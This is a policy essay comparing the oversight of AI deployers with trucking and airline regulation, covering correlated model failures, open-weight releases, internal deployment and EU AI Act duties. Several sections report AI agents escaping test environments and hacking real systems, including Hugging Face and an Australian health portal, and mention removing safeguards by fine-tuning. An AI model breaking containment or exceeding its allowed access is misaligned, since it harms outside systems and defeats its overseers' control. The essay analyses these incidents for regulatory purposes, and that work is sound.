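Unlike trucks, AI systems can harm people far away, their failures can be linked across firms, and people can copy them for free and run them in private. Some of these differences make small deployers harder to oversee than small carriers, while others make oversight easier.

### How much harm can one small deployer do?

The worst accident a one-truck firm is likely to cause is a crash that kills several people. A firm with a thousand trucks has more crashes, but they are no worse. The danger from trucking therefore depends mostly on how far and how carefully people drive, much less on how many firms do the driving. That would not hold for AI if a small deployer of a capable model could cause a disaster out of proportion to its size.

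Suppose every deployer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a severe event, whatever its size, and that these events are independent. With *n* deployers, the chance of at least one is:

chance of at least one severe event = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

This comes to about 1% with 10 deployers and 63% with 1,000. But suppose the 1,000 deployers share the work that the 10 used to do. Each then does a hundredth as much, and if its risk falls in proportion, to 0.001%, the chance of at least one severe event stays at about 1%.

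In trucking, risk shrinks almost in proportion. Moses and Savage estimated in 1993 that a firm's crashes rise with its mileage raised to the power of 0.963, so dividing the same miles among a hundred times as many firms would add only about 19% to the number of crashes. Other exponents give very different results for the 1,000 deployers:

| Exponent | Risk of a deployer that does a hundredth as much | Chance of at least one severe event |
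|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hundredth | 1% |
| 0.963 (trucking) | Slightly more than a hundredth | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | A tenth | 9.5% |
| 0 | The same | 63% |

The right exponent for AI depends on the harm. For a scheduling agent that misses emergencies, the exponent is probably close to 1, because each message is a separate chance to miss one. A thousand small clinics should miss about as many emergencies as ten hospital groups that handle the same total number of messages, unless the clinics check the agent's work less carefully.

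The exponent is closer to 0 when a single use is enough to cause the harm. A criminal who wants help with one cyberattack needs a capable model but not a large business. An agent that escapes its owner's control might also do as much damage from a small office as from a bank. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that a failure at a "relatively inconspicuous deployer" might lead to catastrophe if an agent escaped and copied itself, but they call such risks speculative. Part of this scenario has since happened. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Both are leading AI companies, so these cases are not evidence that small deployers are the more likely source of such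 failures.

Small deployers can download models that are already fairly good at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two recent open-weight models did about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. But a few months can still make a big difference in ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, could not complete the hardest tasks in tests by AISI and its American counterpart.

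People who disagree about whether the spread of AI is dangerous may have different harms in mind. Someone worried about missed emergencies should care mainly about how well small clinics check their systems, but for cyberattacks the number of people who have a capable model matters.

Transport law already sets stricter requirements for small operators that carry dangerous cargo. Congress set the insurance minimum for truckers by cargo rather than by number of trucks, and made it much higher for bulk explosives than for ordinary freight. A similar rule for AI would depend on what the system can do. A clinic whose AI agent could change prescriptions would face stricter rules than a clinic of the same size whose agent could only offer appointments.

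### When every clinic makes the same mistake

A fault in one AI model can affect many deployers at once, whereas one truck driver's fatigue doesn't make other drivers tired. For example, a thousand clinics may use the same model, and if it misreads a certain description of chest pain, it may do so at all of them.

If 1,000 deployers each have a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, the expected number of failures is one a year, whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, about 37% of years have none, and fewer than one year in 200 has five or more. If the deployers always fail together, 999 years in 1,000 have no failures, and all 1,000 deployers fail in the other year.

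Most real cases will be somewhere in between. Let *p* be each deployer's chance of failing and *ρ* the correlation between any two deployers' failures. The variance of the yearly total is then:

variance = *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The square root of the variance measures how far the total in a typical year is from the average. For the 1,000 deployers, it is about 1 when *ρ* is 0, 10 when *ρ* is 0.1 and 32 when *ρ* is 1, so even a weak connection between deployers makes the total much less predictable.

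Shared failures also make a clean record less reassuring. Suppose that 1,000 clinics get through a year without a serious failure. If clinics fail independently and each has a 0.5% yearly risk, a clean year would happen less than 1% of the time, so the risk is very unlikely to be that high. If they all fail together, a clean year would happen 99.5% of the time at the same risk, so a thousand clean records are no better evidence than one. A regulator that pools small deployers' records because each has too few events to judge could therefore become far too confident.

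Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits how much using different models should help. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. With three wrong answers to choose from, random errors would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors.

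Two models agreed more often in these tests if they came from the same company, but also if both were accurate. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Models' agreement on multiple-choice questions may overstate the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people working separately would also agree more often than chance. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, in which case the best models would agree because they were right, and their agreement would count as a shared error.

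Forecasting tests don't depend on an answer key written in advance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies, on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while the typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The human figure comes from earlier research, so the people may have faced different questions. Still, both sets of tests suggest that choosing a different supplier protects a clinic less than one might expect.

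Kim and colleagues simulated how this could affect job applicants in a market where every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. The figure was around 20% when each firm used a randomly chosen model, and it would be 75% if all the firms used one model, because they would all pick the same people. Not all of these rejections are mistakes, since some of the applicants were surely unsuitable for the job. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that a shared model can benefit applicants on average, because firms hire about as many people and those with offers have more choice.

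Deployers that use the same AI model share its failures, just as airlines that fly the same type of aircraft share its design faults. The FAA certifies aircraft designs separately from airlines partly for this reason. A regulator could similarly test a widely used model once and learn something about thousands of deployers. If the model keeps missing the same emergency, the integrator may notice the pattern, and one correction can then fix the problem at every clinic the integrator supplies. Shared failures that happen often are therefore easier to oversee than the separate failings of hundreds of trucking firms. Oversight is harder when shared failures are rare, because the first warning may be a failure everywhere at once.

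### Running a model in private

Roadside inspection works because trucks have to use public roads. A downloaded model can run on a computer in a back office, so an inspector who doesn't know about it has no public place to find it.

In 2024 Kembery described three ways a dangerous model could escape a regulator's notice. The model could be too small for the rules to cover, its developer could fail to report it, or it could serve users from another country. A foreign truck has to pass a border post, where inspectors can check its brakes, but a clinic can use an AI agent in another country without anything physical crossing the border.

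Private use is a bigger problem with criminals than with ordinary deployers. A clinic that lets an agent answer its patients can't easily hide this from them. When an employer screens applicants with software, the people it rejects are evidence of that use, even if they don't know why they were rejected. Kembery also expected that regulators would be more likely to notice a model if more people used it.

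Online models are easier to monitor than trucks. A provider or host could check every decision a model makes if privacy terms allow it, while a small trucking firm can expect a roadside inspection only about once a year.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), object to calling AI either open or closed. They argue that each part of a system, such as its weights, its instructions and the records of how it runs, can be more or less open. A clinic could therefore download an open-weight model and still keep full logs for an inspector, though it could also edit them, as some truckers allegedly do with their electronic logs.

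A provider can also correct or withdraw an online model for everyone at once. On 12 June 2026 Amazon warned White House officials that people could get round the safeguards in Anthropic's Fable model. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the White House then put Fable and another model, Mythos, under export controls covering all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both models because the rule was so complicated to follow. No transport regulator could take one make of truck off the roads so easily, though the withdrawal also cut off careful customers.

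Central control can also make a deployer's checks out of date. When Anthropic first released Fable, it passed some requests to an older model without telling the user if it suspected they were trying to train a rival system. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June. If a provider silently changed the model behind a clinic's scheduling agent, the clinic's earlier tests would no longer apply to the system its patients were using.

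### Nobody can recall a download

FMCSA can order a truck off the road, and a truck that stays in use despite the order eventually wears out. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. Nobel and colleagues point out that it also can't update them, enforce safeguards in them or prevent harmful uses. A regulator therefore has to judge the risk before release, when it knows the least about how people will use the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

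A model may also become more capable after it is published. Kembery cites research in which better prompting and similar techniques improved models as much as training them with 5 to 20 times the computing power. Kembery therefore thought it a mistake to watch only the newest models, since older ones that looked harmless at release could become dangerous later.

Safeguards in a published model may not last, because anyone who downloads it can change it. Researchers are working on safeguards that are harder to undo, such as removing dangerous knowledge from the model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls some of these ideas promising, but reports criticism that they make models less useful or that people can still get round them. Some open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone changes them. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 helped with offensive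 cyber operations without refusing, according to The Decoder.

An honest clinic has no reason to remove safeguards and is more likely to cause trouble by failing to install an update. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it, and a clinic without an engineer may not hear about it.

Downloaded models have advantages for oversight too. A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it, so an inspector can test the exact version a clinic uses and the result will still apply next month. The clinic can also keep its scheduling agent running if the provider withdraws the online version, as Anthropic did in June.

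### Learning from accidents when the technology keeps changing

Narayanan and Kapoor note that society has had more than a century to develop standards for transport safety, and that in the early decades of the car, people did not think manufacturers were responsible for safety. When Congress deregulated airlines, the NTSB was already investigating airline accidents and publishing their causes.

AI has no comparable system. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the scope of this duty is unclear. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. It has also not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. These gaps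 involve one of the world's best-known AI companies, so regulators are even less likely to hear about a mistake at a clinic.

AI also changes faster than accident records accumulate. The Office of Technology Assessment wanted five years of data to identify a trend in fatality rates. A clinic that changed models every six months would go through ten in that time, and the first would be out of use before researchers knew how safe it was.

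Regulators know more about transport than about AI, but the gap is smaller than a century of experience suggests. Truck regulators had decades of data and still asked carriers many audit questions that had no relationship with crashes. Knowledge about how organisations manage risk should also last longer than knowledge about any one model. Someone who reviews an AI agent's decisions and investigates its mistakes is useful to a clinic whichever model it uses.

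AI is also much easier to test than a truck. A developer can give a scheduling agent 10,000 invented messages in an afternoon, including hundreds of emergencies, without putting a patient at risk. These tests could reveal a fault that would take a small clinic decades to discover from its own incidents.

The hard part is writing a test that resembles real use. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this revealed little about whether it could do a lawyer's job. Developers also often save money by having one model mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used this way tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it makes some of the same mistakes and marks them as correct. An integrator that tested its agent this way could miss the errors that all its clinics share.

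### Restrict the models or strengthen the defences?

These differences have led to two opposing views of what governments should do. Kembery set out one in a 2024 dissertation on the "proliferation" of AI. Kembery expected several developments to undermine rules based on computing power: small, hidden and open-weight models, better ways to improve existing models, and computing spread across many machines. Regulators would then see less, have far more people to police and be unable to reverse mistakes. Kembery's remedies included checking the identity of anyone who rents a lot of computing power and giving people access to models without handing over the weights.

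Open-weight models have since narrowed their lag behind closed ones to months, though most small firms would still have to rent machines to run the largest. Kembery was cautious about computing that is spread across many small providers. In 2024 one such network, Akash, offered 85 A100 chips, which were then popular for AI. A mid-sized AI company might own 5,400.

Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that developers and deployers should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, with each industry's ordinary safety rules filling the gaps. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to limit who can have powerful AI. They say the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread, and that limits would push more people onto the same few models. They compare this with the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a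 single worm could infect huge numbers of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the ability to limit and recover from harm wherever it starts. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. They therefore put more trust in email filters, secure browsers and staff training than in the model's refusal to help.

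Their best evidence that ordinary rules can work comes from self-driving cars. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads the market, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. But these were large companies that regulators watched closely, and Cruise had a valuable licence to lose. It is less clear that the same pressures would work on a clinic that has bought an AI agent from a software firm. The trucking record suggests that these pressures are weak when a firm is unlikely to be inspected and has little money to lose.

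Regulating AI industry by industry has an advantage that early truck regulators lacked, because most small AI deployers are existing businesses and many already answer to a regulator. A health authority that licenses clinics knows where they are and can ask about AI on its next visit. *Global AI Governance* (Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, 2024) argues that most countries will find local deployers easier to regulate than foreign AI giants. A government can punish a local firm without help from abroad, and competitors that follow the rules have a reason to want them enforced. This argument holds for legal power, but New York City had legal power over employers within its borders and still missed most of the possible violations in the audits it reviewed.

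The argument has since moved to deliberate misuse. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is really a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They wrote that Thompson agreed with them that AI would change jobs slowly, but thought its unpredictable new abilities justified extraordinary limits on what companies could sell.

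Businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, which gives regulators time, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede in this reply that an attacker doesn't have to wait. They still oppose strict limits because they think nonproliferation would delay dangerous abilities by a few months at most. AISI's figures for hacking support that estimate, at least for now.

But resilience shares a weakness with trucking oversight, because it depends on thousands of organisations each improving their defences, whereas a limit on releases applies to a few large companies. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals and small government agencies, which often have the fewest technical staff, among the places that are poorly defended today. They also admit that the US government is bad at funding and coordinating such improvements. They argue that relying on a single barrier is still worse, because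 everyone is exposed if it breaks.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that keeping AI under control would not require drastic policy changes, though they already supported resilience. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on reform. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want resilience to become central to managing the risks. They still expect organisations to adapt slowly, but say that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change".

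Jackson (2026) reaches a similar view through a different argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND. Jackson expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life. The countries that benefit most from AI would then be those that lose the least to accidents and misuse.

Limits on releases and better defences can also work together, since a delay is useful only if people spend it fixing weaknesses. Suppose a closed model can first exploit a certain kind of software flaw in January. On AISI's figures, a model that anyone can download might gain the same ability between May and August. A bank has staff who can look for the flaw in the meantime, but a small hospital will probably have to rely on its software suppliers.

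## Are a few large AI deployers easier to oversee?

People who worry about thousands of small AI deployers assume that a few large ones would be easier to oversee, which is only partly true. Large deployers are easier to find and to fine. But an AI company can run its most capable systems entirely in-house, where regulators know little about them. It may also have so many customers that a regulator would hesitate to shut it down.

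### What a regulator gains from size

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for model providers, gained its main powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a separate wave of copyright requests, so some of these companies may have had to answer only about copyright. Still, the office had contacted much of the industry within a month, whereas FMCSA could not deliver 18% of its letters to registered users.

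A regulator can have too few staff even when it oversees only a few firms. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is at most 1.3 people for each company that received a request, fewer than the 1.5 inspectors per large airline that the overstretched FAA had in 1985.

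A large operator also does enough for problems to show up in its records. In the early 1990s, according to Savage, 14 established jet airlines made 5.8 million departures a year, or about 414,000 each. Another 14 new airlines made 145,000, or about 10,400 each. At the rates of accidents and incidents that Savage found for each group, the average airline would have had:

established airline: 414,000 × 5.05 ÷ 100,000 = about 21 a year

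new airline: 10,400 × 7.59 ÷ 100,000 = about 0.8 a year

If the established airline became twice as dangerous, its total would rise to about 42 events, and an inspector would notice within a year. The new airline's total would rise to between one and two, but it would have two or more events in about one year in five even if it had not become more dangerous. Similarly, a scheduling agent that mishandles an emergency once every 20 years at a single clinic would do so about 20 times a year across a group of 400 clinics.

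This advantage disappears for rare disasters. Savage gives a rate of 0.34 fatal accidents per million departures for the mid-1990s. At that rate, even an average established airline would have had a fatal accident only about once every seven years.

Large companies can also pay large fines. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly turnover, which is €600 million for a company that takes in €20 billion. FMCSA's average settlement with an ordinary carrier was $6,761. Large companies also have employees who may report them. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Such a channel would be little use for overseeing a firm whose only employee is its owner.

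A regulator can fail to use these advantages. New York City failed to use them with its hiring law, even though most of the employers studied were large or well known.

### AI that outsiders never see

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and help design the next model. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) call this internal deployment, meaning that a system does real work but only inside the organisation that built it. The company is both the provider and the deployer.

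Internal systems often have fewer safeguards than public ones. Some companies use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, because researchers find them more useful. Staff may also let an internal system change the company's code or start training runs, which a public chatbot can't do. Kwon and Casper found gaps in how all four sets of rules they examined dealt with such systems in January 2026: the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a proposed federal law called AIREA.

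It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal use. The California and New York laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before releasing a model or using it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company whose engineers relied on a model every day might argue that it was still experimenting. The federal bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on deploying non-compliant systems would not apply to a system used only inside the company.

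The EU's AI Act goes further, because it covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Kwon and Casper conclude that it probably covers most internal deployment. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, as well as testing done before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper read both exemptions narrowly and argue that a company speeding up its own commercial research should not qualify for the research exemption.

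Assessments also go out of date. A company has to keep a public product fairly stable for its customers, but it can change an internal model every day. California and New York require a summary of internal risks every quarter. The EU's code of practice requires a new assessment when a model changes materially, but the provider decides which changes are material.

Suppose a company counts a change as material if it raises a model's score on some test by at least 10%. If it compares each version only with the one before, ten updates of 5% each would never trigger a new assessment, although together they would raise the score by 63%:

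1.05¹⁰ = 1.63

A regulator could close part of this gap by requiring the company to compare each new version with the last one it assessed. The second update would then trigger a review.

The lack of information is the hardest gap to close. An internal system doesn't have the users who complain about a public chatbot or the researchers who look for its faults. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code and model weights, but the department would first have to know which company to ask. New York requires large developers to register every two years, which identifies the companies but not the systems they run. In the EU, a provider must send the Commission a detailed report on a model when putting it on the market. For a purely internal model, the Commission mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures.

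Kwon and Casper analysed the text of the laws, and regulators may manage better in practice. With only thirty or so companies, a regulator could ask each one for a list of its internal systems every month. The regulator would still depend on the companies' honesty, much as FMCSA once relied on new carriers to certify their own fitness.

### The agents that left their test environments

Several AI companies had accidents of this kind within months. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had reported an intrusion the week before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that one of the models was more capable than anything OpenAI had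 released, and that OpenAI had lowered the safeguards for the test.

OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the weeks after the disclosure, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. One of Anthropic's Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations.

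An earlier incident in Australia shows how long the authorities can remain unaware of a breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents the government released to parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending without the usual safeguards broke into a government agency's health statistics portal. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching back through billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed the agency's address for public tip-offs. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days later.

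OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The search is a good argument for large deployers, because few small firms would have kept the records it searched or had the staff to search them. But OpenAI then took about four more weeks to tell the agency. California allows developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and New York allows 72 hours. This incident may not have been serious enough to count under either law, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI was slow. The agency also took about a day and a half to notice OpenAI's email.

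The European Commission learned of the summer's incidents sooner but has moved slowly since. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave it documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The topics the office has raised with leading providers include whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

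*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January. On 6 December the Commission's position was that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's exclusion for testing before release seems to fit OpenAI's unreleased model best. It is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named, if that was already on the market. The Commission knows which companies were involved and roughly what happened. Its difficulty is establishing that it can punish them,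 rather than having too many firms to watch.

### A weak regulator with few firms to watch

The FAA had similar advantages in the 1990s but used them poorly. Savage's comparison for 1991 to 1995 covers only 38 scheduled airlines flying under the stricter rules for large aircraft. Senior FAA officials resigned or retired after the 1996 ValuJet crash exposed gaps in the agency's oversight.

Savage notes that when GAO listed its 31 critical reports in 1996, it found that serious problems with the inspection programme had remained unresolved for nearly a decade.

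The FAA also had a duty to promote aviation, which Congress removed only after the crash. Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, argued that this duty had made the agency too friendly with the airlines. She had quarrelled publicly with the head of the FAA, so her view was not neutral. GAO's reports support the charge that inspection was poor, but a shortage of inspectors, rather than friendliness with the airlines, could explain much of that.

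ValuJet was a new airline, so the case is better evidence of a weak regulator than of the dangers of large firms. The 14 new airlines in Savage's figures together made only about 2% of departures. If anything, the crash supports the worry that an inexperienced operator may grow faster than its safety management. But it also shows that an agency can neglect a firm it licensed and could visit at any time.

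A regulator that deals with the same few companies for years may become reluctant to confront them. The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers a "first tool of choice" for checking compliance. This is a sensible start, and truck inspectors in the 1980s also used their first visits to educate, but it works less well if companies come to expect nothing more than discussion. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the AI Office's choices in its first months of enforcement will affect whether providers take the code of practice seriously.

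### When is a threat to suspend a company believable?

FMCSA can shut down a one-truck carrier without disrupting freight, because another truck will take the load. If the Commission suspended a model that 100,000 organisations used, many of them might have to stop work. The provider therefore has less reason to fear suspension than a small firm does.

The number of customers alone doesn't create the problem. Suppose a faulty model does harm worth *h* a week at each of *n* deployers, and going without a model costs a deployer *c* a week. Let *u* be the share of deployers that can't quickly find a replacement. Suspending the model does more good than harm if:

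*n* × *h* > *n* × *u* × *c*

The *n* cancels, which leaves *h* > *u* × *c*. Suppose the harm is €200 a week per deployer, and going without costs a deployer €1,000 a week. If the supplier is small, its rivals might take on all but 5% of its customers. Suspension would then cost an average of €50 per deployer, and the regulator should go ahead. If the supplier is so large that rivals can take on only half of its customers, the average cost is €500, and the regulator should look for another remedy.

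The number of customers does matter when the victims are outsiders, as they were when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Suspending a company with more customers then costs more, even though the harm doesn't grow with the customer base. Suspending a company with 500 customers, 5% of whom can't switch, costs €25,000 a week. Suspending one with 100,000 customers, half of whom can't switch, costs €50 million a week. A regulator that weighed the harm only against these costs would tolerate 2,000 times as much harm from the larger company before suspending it.

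If the danger comes from a test or an internal system, the regulator could avoid much of this disruption by stopping only that activity and letting the company keep serving its customers. Threatening to do this would be more believable than threatening to withdraw a public model, but the regulator would need clear legal power over internal use, and Kwon and Casper found gaps in that power.

Governments sometimes restrict models despite the disruption to customers, as the White House did with its export controls on Anthropic's models, although those were not a penalty for breaking a safety rule. A European Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines disrupt customers less, so they are probably the more credible threat against a large provider.

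### Do regulators punish large firms less?

The FAA fined some of the best-known airlines after its 1984 audits, so the transport record offers little support for the idea that large firms escape punishment altogether.

The higher rate of FAA penalties that GAO found at newer jet airlines could be a sign of leniency towards established ones, but the newer airlines also had more incidents. A fair test would compare penalties for similar violations. For example, if new airlines had 50% more incidents per departure and twice as many penalties, the FAA would have penalised them a third more often per incident:

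2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33

Even this could mislead, because some violations are worse than others, and new airlines had fewer pilot deviations than established ones.

Airlines may differ more in the kind of penalty they receive than in the number. The best-known airlines paid fines, while ValuJet stopped flying. Regulators may avoid suspensions that would strand many customers, but this contrast is weak evidence of that because ValuJet had just had a fatal crash.

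A government can afford to station inspectors at every company only when there are few companies. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. A government could place inspectors inside thirty AI companies but not inside 787,189 trucking firms. It would still have to give the inspectors the legal right to see internal systems and be willing to act on what they found.

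## Can duties be placed on the companies that supply small deployers?

A regulator that can't visit ten thousand clinics may still be able to visit the twenty software firms that sell them scheduling agents. Rules for those suppliers can prevent faults that many clinics share. The rules help much less when a clinic never checks the agent's bookings, and some have no effect if the clinic runs a downloaded model on its own computer.

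Transport law uses this approach unevenly. American freight brokers can now be sued for choosing a dangerous carrier, but large airlines have no legal duty to check the safety of their domestic partners.

### How much could a supplier prevent?

Suppose 20 integrators supply 8,000 of the 10,000 clinics, and the other 2,000 set up their own agents. A regulator with enough staff for 1,000 visits a year would need ten years to visit every clinic once. It could visit every integrator monthly with 240 visits a year.

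The benefit of a duty on suppliers depends on how much AI use they serve (*c*), what share of the incidents in that use comes from things they control (*q*), and how many of those incidents the duty prevents (*e*):

share of all incidents prevented = *c* × *q* × *e*

If the integrators account for 80% of use, control the causes of half the incidents and prevent half of those, the duty would prevent 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, of all incidents. Visiting a tenth of the clinics each year would prevent about 3% if each visit cut a clinic's incidents by 30%, which is Moses and Savage's lower estimate for trucking firms that failed an audit and then improved. The figures for the integrators are guesses, but even if the 20% is several times too high, the duty would still prevent more incidents than the visits.

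The advantage shrinks as clinics leave their suppliers. If half of the integrators' customers switched to downloaded models that they set up themselves, the duty would prevent only 10% of incidents. The methods below differ mainly in whether they still work after a download:

| Method | Online model | Downloaded model | Modified download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on model providers | Yes | Mostly before release | Original version only |
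| Safeguards built into the model | Yes | Until a user removes them | Often lost |
| Checks by hosts | Yes | On rented machines | On rented machines |
| Registering deployers or agents | If they register | If they register | If they register |
| Supplier liability and insurance | Yes | If a company sold the product | May shift to whoever modified it |
| Limits on open-weight release | No | Before release | Before release |

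### What the EU asks of model providers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the law as amended in July 2026, lists four. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the authorities on request
- tell integrators what the model can and can't do
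- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

None of these duties requires the provider to watch how deployers use the model or to stop careless ones. The information for integrators probably matters most to a clinic's patients, because an integrator that knows the model misjudges vague descriptions of pain can send such messages to a human.

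Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write documentation for authorities or integrators. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it without monetisation. Many open-weight models may not qualify. For example, ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that under the licence for Kimi K3, large businesses that resell access to the model need a separate agreement with its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI.

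Providers of the most advanced models have heavier duties, even if the models are open-source. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Teichmann defends this division of labour by arguing that duties should fall on whoever controls a risk, can foresee it, benefits from the system and can act. A model provider can foresee that people will try to write malware with its model, while a hospital can foresee that its doctors will trust a diagnostic tool too much. The provider has the experts to test a model thoroughly, but only the hospital can test it on its own patients.

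Teichmann expects these principles to work together, but they can conflict when the deployer is small. A clinic with three doctors controls whether anyone reviews the agent's bookings and benefits from skipping the review, but it may be unable to judge how often the agent makes mistakes. A sensible rule would have the integrator do the difficult part, for example by showing the clinic twenty randomly chosen bookings a day, and have the clinic review them.

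Teichmann also wants providers of the most advanced models to keep track of important downstream uses, so that they can warn people about newly discovered risks, much as a manufacturer does in a product recall. This would be easy for online models. For downloaded models, a provider could at least publish warnings and offer a mailing list. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by Dries Buytaert, founder of the free website software Drupal, describes how Drupal's security team does this. The team prepares a fix in private, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade, though it can't force them to.

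### When does a small firm become a provider?

A small firm that modifies a model could in principle take on all of these duties. Teichmann considers it unclear when this would happen, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a threshold. A firm becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, it only has to document its own changes. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with them.

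For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the modification would need about 2.3 million chip-hours and cost about $4.6 million. No clinic and very few integrators will use that much compute by accident.

This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. A firm could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests using a tiny fraction of the computing power that would make it a provider. Teichmann suggests considering how far the model's behaviour has changed and whether the new version is for a high-risk use. That would be a better measure of danger, but a small firm would find it much harder to know in advance whether the rule applied to it.

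High-risk systems have a separate rule with no computing threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The Act counts emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. A clinic might therefore acquire a provider's duties without changing the software if it bought an agent to book appointments and then began relying on it to decide who needs emergency care.

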